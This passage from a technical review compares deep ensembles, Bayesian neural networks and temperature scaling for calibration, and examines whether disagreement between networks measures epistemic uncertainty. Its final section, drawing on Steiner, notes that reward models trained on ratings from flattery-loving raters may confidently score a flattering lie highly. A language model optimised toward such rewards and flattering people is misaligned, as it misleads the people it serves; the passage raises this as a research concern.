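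Ashukha and colleagues trained 128 networks for each of four architectures on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, and 50 networks on ImageNet. The methods fell into three groups:

- **Cyclical methods** came closest to deep ensembles. They repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate during one long run and save networks along the way. On the CIFAR datasets, their value kept growing almost in proportion to the number of saved networks.
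- **Methods that explore around one solution**, including SWAG, did worse and levelled off as samples were added.
- **Monte Carlo dropout, variational inference and the Laplace approximation** did worst.

Most methods needed dozens of samples to match a few separately trained networks. For three of the four architectures on CIFAR-10, a single ordinary network came close to dropout, variational inference and Laplace once each had a fitted temperature. In these cases, fitting that one number to the ordinary network provided most of the improvement the Bayesian methods had seemed to offer. Deep ensembles instead rose in the rankings after rescaling, moving up to first place for two of the architectures on CIFAR-100.

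The variational result is weaker evidence than it looks. Ashukha and colleagues divided most of the KL penalty by 10,000 or more on the CIFAR datasets to stop the networks from underfitting. This penalty keeps the distribution over weights wide, so weakening it probably made their variational networks resemble ordinary ones. They also took most settings from the original papers and tested only on data like the training data.

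The methods rank differently when training computation is taken into account. A snapshot ensemble, one of the cyclical methods, needed 40 epochs for each saved network, compared with 300 or 400 for a separately trained one. On average, methods that save networks along one run matched deep ensembles on CIFAR with between a half and a fifth as many epochs. But they needed more networks to match them, so prediction took up to 25 times as much computation. Someone who trains once and predicts millions of times would usually prefer the deep ensemble.

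Test-time augmentation averages a network's predictions over randomly cropped and flipped copies of the same image. On ImageNet, after temperature scaling, a single network with test-time augmentation scored surprisingly close to a plain deep ensemble that used the same number of forward passes, without the need to train several networks. Giving each ensemble member a different random crop also improved the ensemble without adding forward passes. Without temperature scaling, the crops worsened the ensemble's likelihood even though they raised its accuracy, so comparing unscaled likelihoods would have hidden the benefit. The gains for strong ensembles were smaller on CIFAR, whose tiny images leave less room for different crops.

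### One larger network instead of several

In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) asked whether an ensemble has any advantage over a single network that predicts equally well. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one wider network, WideResNet-18-4. Both had a Brier score of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected by the same procedure, on which networks are less accurate.

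The ensemble and the wider network also tended to help on the same images. Abe and colleagues measured how much each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 for each image. The two improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, about what one would expect between two ensembles.

An ordinary network's accuracy on shifted data is largely predictable from its accuracy on familiar data. If averaging gave special protection against shift, ensembles would do better than this relationship predicts. In a broader test, Abe and colleagues fitted trend lines to single networks and to ensembles of four, drawing on 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 for ImageNet. The coefficients of the two lines differed by at most 1%. They also found no discernible advantage in NLL or Brier score, or for ensembles that combined different architectures.

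The evidence on calibration is a little less direct. A network's ECE on familiar data barely predicted its ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend to compare ensembles with. Abe and colleagues instead used a squared version of the error. It showed a trend on CIFAR-10, which ensembles followed, but on ImageNet the networks split into two groups by architecture. Averaging over a posterior can even do worse than such a trend would predict. For example, HMC beat ordinary training on familiar images but not on corrupted ones.

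Abe and colleagues' claim applies only to a single network that already matches the ensemble on familiar data. Their claim and Ovadia and colleagues' finding that wider networks did no better under shift can both be right if those wider networks still fell short of ten averaged networks on clean images.

Abe and colleagues concede that training such a network isn't always straightforward, and describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve almost any network. They matched their pairs on score rather than computation, so the result doesn't show which option requires less computation. It applies only to large neural networks and may not hold for ensembles of simpler models. It does undermine the idea that an ensemble's robustness comes from something a single network can't have.

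### Interatomic potentials

Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks Versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, compared deep ensembles with variational inference outside image classification. They trained small networks as interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms in place of a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. The datasets were 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide, a 20% subset of those structures, and 7,165 organic molecules. They compared an ensemble of five networks with a mean-field variational network and a "radial" one, which multiplies all the weights' random deviations by a shared random number.

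The calibration error in the table compares how often the true energy falls inside the predicted intervals with how often it should. The NLL can be negative because it uses a probability density, which can exceed 1.

| Data | Method | Mean error, meV per atom | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titanium dioxide, all | Mean-field | 21 | −2.9 | 0.13 |
| | Radial | 21 | −2.2 | 0.06 |
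| | Ensemble | 6 | −4.2 | 0.10 |
| Titanium dioxide, 20% | Mean-field | 54 | −0.5 | 0.27 |
| | Radial | 77 | 58 | 0.05 |
| | Ensemble | 35 | −3.3 | 0.20 |
| Organic molecules | Mean-field | 7.7 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| | Radial | 7.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| | Ensemble | 7.1 | −4.3 | 0.14 |

The ensemble had the best NLL every time. The paper concludes that it also had the lowest calibration error, but the radial network's was lower on both titanium dioxide datasets. With 20% of the data, the radial network had the lowest calibration error in the table and by far the worst NLL. Farris and colleagues attribute this to a few very large errors with tiny predicted uncertainties. An error of 20 predicted standard deviations adds 200 to the NLL for that structure, but it counts as only one more miss in the calibration error.

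On titanium dioxide, the ensemble's better NLL is partly due to its much smaller errors. The molecules allow a better comparison of the uncertainty estimates because all three methods had similar errors on them. The rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.44 for the ensemble, 0.15 for the mean-field network and 0.11 for the radial network.

The study did not include a simple correction as a baseline. One option, similar to temperature scaling, is to multiply every predicted standard deviation by a single number fitted on held-out data. The variational networks' average predicted standard deviations on the molecules were 6 and 4 meV per atom, while their root mean square errors were about 13, so rescaling would probably have improved their NLL considerably. It couldn't have changed the rank correlations. The study also had no shifted test set.

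Training on all the titanium dioxide data took 1.3 hours for the ensemble, 1.2 for the mean-field network and 0.9 for the radial one. Prediction took 0.03 seconds for the ensemble and 0.64 and 0.71 seconds for the variational networks, which averaged 20 samples. An ensemble therefore isn't always the slower option, at least when the networks are small.

### Which older rankings hold?

In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the de facto gold standard, but they support this with benchmarks from 2019 and 2020. They also describe an alternative that needs less computation, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). It constrains the hidden layers so that inputs far from the training data stay far from it in feature space, and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. They rate its calibration as equal to a deep ensemble's, with little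 more computation than a single forward pass. However, they cite a 2022 study which found that the reliability of such single-pass methods depends on architecture and training.

Newer experiments partly support the earlier ranking. Zamyatin and colleagues (2026) also found that deep ensembles were better calibrated than Monte Carlo dropout. Jordahn and colleagues (2025) found, as Ashukha and colleagues had, that separate solutions matter more than the spread around each one. On interatomic potentials, ensembles again had better NLL than variational inference, but not consistently lower calibration error.

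The claim that averaging improves calibration without further correction has held up less well, because it depends on the ensemble members being overconfident. Several newer image networks are not overconfident, and neither were the networks in McAfee and Barnes's climate ensembles.

When test data resemble the training data, temperature scaling is still hard to improve on for calibration alone. In Rahaman and Thiery's CIFAR-100 experiment, temperature-scaled single networks had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than a temperature-scaled ensemble, but a much worse negative log-likelihood (NLL). A single network is therefore enough if confidence only needs to match accuracy on average, but the need for better predictions can justify the extra compute of an ensemble or a larger network.

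The table lists computational requirements and ECE from three studies. M is the number of ensemble members, and a dash means there is no figure for that test. The networks differ between studies, so ECE values are comparable only within a column. The last column repeats the 2019 medians over corrupted sets.

| Method | Training runs | Passes per prediction | Familiar CIFAR-100, Rahaman and Thiery | Familiar CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Zamyatin and colleagues | Corrupted CIFAR-10, Ovadia and colleagues |
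|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 0.098 | 0.034 | 0.323 | 0.127 |
| Single network with temperature | 1 | 1 | 0.021 | – | – | 0.049 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 1 per sample | – | 0.021 | 0.251 | 0.034 |
| Mean-field variational | 1, with twice the parameters | 1 per sample | – | – | – | 0.064 |
| Last-layer variational | 1 | 1, plus repeats of the last layer | – | – | – | 0.135 |
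| Deep ensemble | M | M | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.206 | 0.037 |
| Deep ensemble with temperature | M | M | 0.034 | – | – | – |

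## Does disagreement between networks measure epistemic uncertainty?

Calibration tests use only the average prediction of an ensemble or a Bayesian neural network. The spread of the members' predictions is used to decide which inputs a person should review, flag unfamiliar inputs and choose which examples to label next. In these uses, people usually treat disagreement as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. That is reasonable where members have learned different rules from the same data, as in the cat-on-grass example. But disagreement also depends on the size of the networks and the method that produced them, and members can all agree on a wrong answer.

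### Splitting the entropy in two

The entropy of a prediction with two classes, measured in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of a binary prediction, measured in bits, is 0 when the prediction is certain and 1 when the probability is 0.5. In the standard decomposition, the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction counts as total uncertainty, and the average entropy of its members' predictions counts as aleatoric uncertainty. The difference, which counts as epistemic uncertainty, is the mutual information that Jain and Bates used to study deep ensembles.

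Suppose one member gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their average is 0.7, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. The members' entropies are 0.469 and 1 bit, which average 0.734. The mutual information is 0.881 − 0.734 = 0.147 bits. If one of the two members is right, finding out which would remove 0.147 bits of uncertainty about the label on average. Mutual information is symmetric, so seeing the label would also provide an average of 0.147 bits about which member is right.

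| Members' probabilities | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.734 | 0.147 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first and last rows have the same average prediction, and only the split distinguishes them. The first row corresponds to Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example of a weather forecaster who is very certain that the chance of rain is 50%. In the last row, the members are certain of opposite answers.

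### Conflict and ignorance

The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are controversial, although nobody disputes the arithmetic. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance. If a coin has never been tossed and every bias is equally likely, the total uncertainty is 1 bit. Only 0.28 bits of this is mutual information, which counts as epistemic, and the other 0.72 counts as aleatoric. If we instead know that the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability, the mutual information is higher, at 1 bit, even though we know more about the coin.

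Both numbers correctly measure only how much learning the bias would help to predict the next toss. Learning it would make the outcome certain for the second coin, but usually not for the first. Mutual information is therefore a poor way to rank states of ignorance.

The aleatoric part has a similar problem, since 0.72 bits is an average over all possible biases. The untossed coin's true aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit if the coin is fair and zero if it has two heads. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that one can't estimate the noise in the labels separately from one's ignorance about them.

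They also object that the same spread can give different mutual information. Two members at 0.7 and 0.3 give 0.119 bits, while members at 1 and 0.6 give 0.236. This objection is weaker, because the right measure depends on the loss. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue for defining uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. With squared error, this definition gives the variance, and both pairs have the same epistemic part, 0.04. With the NLL, it gives entropy, and the same difference in probability counts for more near 0 or 1 because the NLL penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

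Wimmer and colleagues compared deep ensembles of ten networks with Laplace approximations. They expected the aleatoric part of the uncertainty to start low and rise towards its true value as the training set grew, but in three of four cases it started high and fell. They also trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them random polygons. The Laplace approximation attributed almost all the additional uncertainty to the epistemic part, while the deep ensemble raised both parts. The Laplace approximation also gave about five times as much total uncertainty. Uncertainty about the same unfamiliar image can therefore look mainly epistemic or partly aleatoric, depending on the method.

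### An estimate of what more data would change

If epistemic uncertainty means the uncertainty that more data would remove, it equals the current entropy minus the entropy after unlimited data. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that mutual information only estimates this difference and can be far off.

Mutual information can be a poor estimate of how much uncertainty more data would remove in a particular case. If a coin has landed heads ten times in a row and the prior over its bias is uniform, the probability of another head is 0.92, the total uncertainty is 0.414 bits and the mutual information is 0.051 bits. Further tosses would eventually remove all 0.414 bits if the coin has two heads, eight times the estimate, but none if its true bias is 0.92. These errors cancel on average over many coins whose biases really are spread evenly. With an approximate posterior over a network's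 weights, the estimate may be wrong even on average, since both the prior and the approximation may be wrong.

Mutual information is still useful for choosing which examples to label, where researchers call it BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement). Bickford Smith and colleagues explain that it also approximates how much the next label would reduce uncertainty about the parameters, which doesn't require forecasting the effect of unlimited data. However, it is not the best choice when the goal is better predictions, because a label can reduce uncertainty about parameters that have little effect on the predictions that matter.

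The practical defence of using disagreement is that many applications need only a good ranking of inputs. Jain and Bates accept that mutual information has drawbacks, but use it because it is well established and has worked in practice. In their experiments, a deep ensemble ranked inputs much as the part of their bootstrap estimate due to variation between seeds did, with rank correlations from 0.87 to 0.96. That agreement doesn't show that the variation between seeds is large where data are missing.

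### Ensemble variance in random-feature models

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study what the variation between seeds measures in random-feature regressors, which are simple enough to analyze. A random-feature regressor is a network with one hidden layer whose hidden weights stay at their random initial values, so training changes only the output weights. It is over-parameterized if it has more hidden units, D, than training examples, N. Many choices of output weights then fit the training data exactly, and gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest ones. Each ensemble member has its own random hidden weights, but all members train on the same data.

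As D grows, the randomness of the individual units averages out, and the model approaches a single function, h_∞. Dern and colleagues' theorem states that an infinite ensemble of models with finite D also averages to h_∞. The variance of the members' predictions is then

Var[h(x)] = E[(h(x) − h_∞(x))²]

In other words, disagreement measures how far a member's prediction would typically move if one made the model infinitely wide.

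Despite the theorem's wording, the equality is not always exact. With one training example whose target is 1, a model's prediction is Σ a_i b_i / Σ a_i², where a_i and b_i are the outputs of unit i on the training input and the new input. Suppose each unit is equally likely to have (a_i, b_i) = (1, 1) or (2, 8), which the theorem's assumptions allow. Models with two units then predict 2.95 on average, while the infinitely wide model predicts 3.4. As the number of units D grows, this discrepancy shrinks like 1/D, faster than the members' spread, which shrinks like 1/√D, so the interpretation still holds approximately for wide models. In Dern and colleagues' test with ReLU units and six training points, the average of 10,000 models was indistinguishable from the infinitely wide one.

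There is a special case in which disagreement does have a Bayesian meaning. If the features are Gaussian, the ensemble's variance is

s²(x) · ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1)

where s²(x) is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and ‖h_∞‖ measures the size of the fitted function. Disagreement then ranks inputs exactly as Bayesian uncertainty would. Its size still depends on the width. With 1,000 training examples, going from 2,001 hidden units to 11,001 cuts the variance to a tenth, although nobody has collected any more data.

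With more realistic features, even the ranking can change. For ReLU units with N = 6 and D = 200, Dern and colleagues found that the variances of the ensemble and the Gaussian process differed substantially across the input range. The ensemble's variance isn't a standard frequentist quantity either, because it leaves out the variation due to the data.

The theorem applies only partly to ordinary networks, whose hidden layers are also trained. In the random-feature model, widening the members makes them all converge on one function. Ordinary networks can learn different features, such as shape in one and background in another, and widening them does not necessarily remove that difference. On a housing dataset, Dern and colleagues found that ensembles of trained networks had errors similar to those of single networks with the same total number of parameters. Similarly, Abe and colleagues found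 that averaging and widening help on the same images. But Dern and colleagues' main network experiments compare predictions and errors, not the variance between members. They make it plausible that limited width causes some of the disagreement in real ensembles, but they don't show how much.

### Why disagreement can shrink as networks grow

Kirsch (2024) reports in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that epistemic uncertainty measured by disagreement collapses as models become more complex. He found this in networks ranging from small fully connected ones to ResNets and Vision Transformers. He proposes that this happens because a large network acts as an implicit ensemble, already averaging over many smaller networks inside it.

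Suppose each small network has an equal chance of giving "cat" a probability of 0.95 or 0.05 for the photograph of a cat on grass. A large ensemble of these networks has an average prediction of 0.5, a total uncertainty of 1 bit and a mutual information of 0.71 bits. Now let every member be the average of 100 independent small networks. The members' outputs then cluster around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the mutual information falls to about 0.006 bits. The average prediction is still 0.5, so the total uncertainty hasn't changed. Almost all of it now counts as aleatoric, although a single labelled photograph of a cat on grass would still help as much as before.

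Kirsch demonstrated the collapse in explicit ensembles of ensembles. He also developed ways to extract varied sub-models from large networks, which recovered epistemic uncertainty. This supports his explanation, but large networks could also agree for a better reason, such as having all learned the right rule. Implicit averaging can't be the only effect of size, because it would raise the members' own entropy, and the members' average entropy fell considerably when Wimmer and colleagues gave each ensemble member more capacity. Low disagreement between large networks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how disagreement changes with size on the same task.

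### Errors that all members share

Disagreement also leaves out any error that the members have in common. If p is the true probability, p_m is a member's prediction and p̄ is the average, then

mean of (p_m − p)² = (p̄ − p)² + variance of the p_m

An ensemble reveals only the last term. Suppose five networks have all learned to classify by the background. For the cat on grass, they give "cat" probabilities from 0.03 to 0.07, when the correct probability is 0.95. The variance of their predictions is 0.0002, but the squared error of their average is 0.81. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026) cites an argument by Jiménez and colleagues that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete because they miss this bias.

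Members share such errors because they have the same training data, which here include no cat on grass, and the same architecture, which can favour the same rule in all of them. *Neural uncertainty estimation review article (for alignment)*, a LessWrong post by Steiner, suggests combining different architectures, because networks with the same architecture extrapolate similarly. This helps only if different architectures make different mistakes, and Abe and colleagues found no discernible advantage from such mixtures in NLL or Brier score.

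The training objective can also remove disagreement. In Steiner's example, a coin lands heads 51% of the time and each network learns to bet on the outcome. Every network correctly bets on heads, even though the next toss is almost completely uncertain, so one can't read their agreement as confidence that the coin will land heads. If the networks were trained to predict probabilities instead, each would output 0.51, which would show the uncertainty.

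### Testing the spread against outcomes

No dataset contains the true epistemic uncertainty of a prediction, so researchers usually test estimates of it indirectly, for example by checking how well the estimates identify unfamiliar inputs. Hoarau proposes a more direct test, epistemic calibration, which requires an ensemble's average prediction to match the observed frequency for each pattern of member predictions, not just for each value of the average.

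Suppose two networks' predictions average 0.7 on each of 200 inputs. On 100 inputs both networks predict 0.7, and on the other 100 one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.5. If the event happens on 80 inputs in the first group and 60 in the second, it happens on 70% overall, so the average is calibrated in the ordinary sense. But it isn't epistemically calibrated, because whether the networks disagree helps predict the outcome even when the average is known.

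Hoarau shows that an equivalent condition is that the members' variance equals their mean squared distance from the observed frequency. In the first group, the variance is 0 and the squared distance from 0.8 is 0.01. In the second group, the variance is 0.04 and the mean squared distance from 0.6 is 0.05. The expected epistemic calibration error averages the absolute gap between these two quantities, which is 0.01 in both groups. This error becomes difficult to estimate with more members, because dividing the predictions of five members into ten intervals each would create 100,000 bins, most of them empty. One may need to cluster similar patterns of predictions instead.

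The variance cancels in the gap between the two quantities, leaving only the squared difference between the observed frequency and the average prediction. The test therefore doesn't check whether the spread is large enough. For first tosses of coins from the bag with evenly spread biases, a single network that always gives 0.5 passes just as well as an ensemble that represents the unknown biases correctly, even though the single network has no spread. The test can detect a spread that is related to errors in the average, but it can't detect when epistemic uncertainty is missing entirely.

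This limits what one can conclude from Hoarau's results. On a task derived from CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect, which switches off individual weights instead of units, were quite well calibrated in this sense. Random forests, which average many decision trees, did worst among the methods whose uncertainty comes from members' variance. Dropout's good result doesn't conflict with Djupskås and colleagues' finding that dropout intervals can fail to widen in gaps between training points, because epistemic calibration doesn't require wider intervals there. Bayesian logistic regression was almost perfectly calibrated on artificial data that suited its assumptions but was among the worst of these methods on the CIFAR-10 task, so calibration depends heavily on whether the model fits the problem.

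### Sets of predictions instead of distributions

Another way to represent ignorance is to avoid assigning weights to the members. A credal set is a convex set of plausible probability distributions. It can be built from the lowest and highest probability that any member gives to each class. If two members give a class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the range is 0.5 to 0.9, and its width, 0.4, can serve as the measure of epistemic uncertainty. Complete ignorance about a coin gives a range from 0 to 1, which has the maximum width. This avoids the low score of 0.28 that mutual information gives to a uniform distribution. However, a single outlying member can set the range, and adding members can widen the range but never narrow it.

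*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same member predictions for both, so that differences in accuracy couldn't affect the result. The predictions came from six methods, including deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference. The table gives averages over the six methods for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The first two columns of numbers give each measure's AUROC for separating familiar images from house numbers (SVHN) and from pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The last column gives the average accuracy on the remaining test images as one rejects more of the uncertain ones.

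| Measure | Representation | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST | Accuracy after rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 0.766 | 0.864 | 0.9807 |
| Variance | Distribution | 0.769 | 0.847 | 0.9815 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 0.817 | 0.873 | 0.9823 |
| Entropy difference | Set | 0.780 | 0.874 | 0.9764 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Set | 0.804 | 0.863 | 0.9819 |
| Generalized Hartley | Set | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.9822 |

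The Wasserstein measure is based on the members' distance from a central prediction. The entropy difference is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Maximum mean imprecision is the widest probability range for any group of classes, and the generalized Hartley measure also accounts for how many classes the set fails to distinguish. With two classes, the last two measures reduce to the width of the probability range.

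The best set measure detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the best distribution measure, but the two were practically tied on rejection. On SVHN, replacing mutual information with the Wasserstein measure raised the AUROC by 0.051, while switching from the Wasserstein measure to the best set measure added only 0.013. The choice of measure therefore mattered more than the choice between sets and distributions. Using a set isn't enough if the measure is poor. The entropy difference, for example, is 1 bit both for the range from 0 to 1 and for the much narrower range from 0.5 to 1. The generalized Hartley measure needs a calculation for every subset of the classes, which is practical for the 1,024 subsets of ten classes but not for the subsets of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

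Credal sets built this way can't correct an error the networks share, since their ranges come from those same networks. If five networks give the label "cat" probabilities from 0.03 to 0.07 for the cat on grass, the range excludes the right answer.

### Uncertainty about the training procedure

For some problems, it is unclear what the networks should learn. Steiner became interested in uncertainty estimates because he wanted to put error bars on an AI system's model of human values. He concludes that disagreement between networks measures how consistently a given training procedure produces the same answer, but doesn't capture uncertainty about which procedure to use.

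For example, suppose ten networks learn to predict how people rate descriptions of situations. If the raters like flattery, all ten networks may confidently give a high score to a flattering lie. More ratings of the same kind would make the networks agree more closely, but wouldn't show whether ratings are a good guide to what people value. The same would be true of an ensemble of reward models (networks that score a language model's responses) if they all learned from the same ratings.

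Training some members on ratings and others on people's choices would make their disagreement reflect some of this uncertainty. But someone would have to decide which procedures to include and how to weight them, and there are no correct labels for human values to check those decisions against. Steiner raises a similar problem for concepts inside a network. If one trains a dozen models and finds the direction in each that represents "dog", the spread of those directions depends on the method used to find them and isn't the models' total uncertainty about dogs.

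He suggests thinking of training as communication, in which people try to convey something through the architecture and the data, and the AI system should be uncertain about how to interpret it. He admits he doesn't yet know exactly what he wants from such an estimate. One idea he mentions is a game that rewards an AI system for finding diverse interpretations of human concepts, so that ordinary aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty within the game would capture the missing uncertainty about values.
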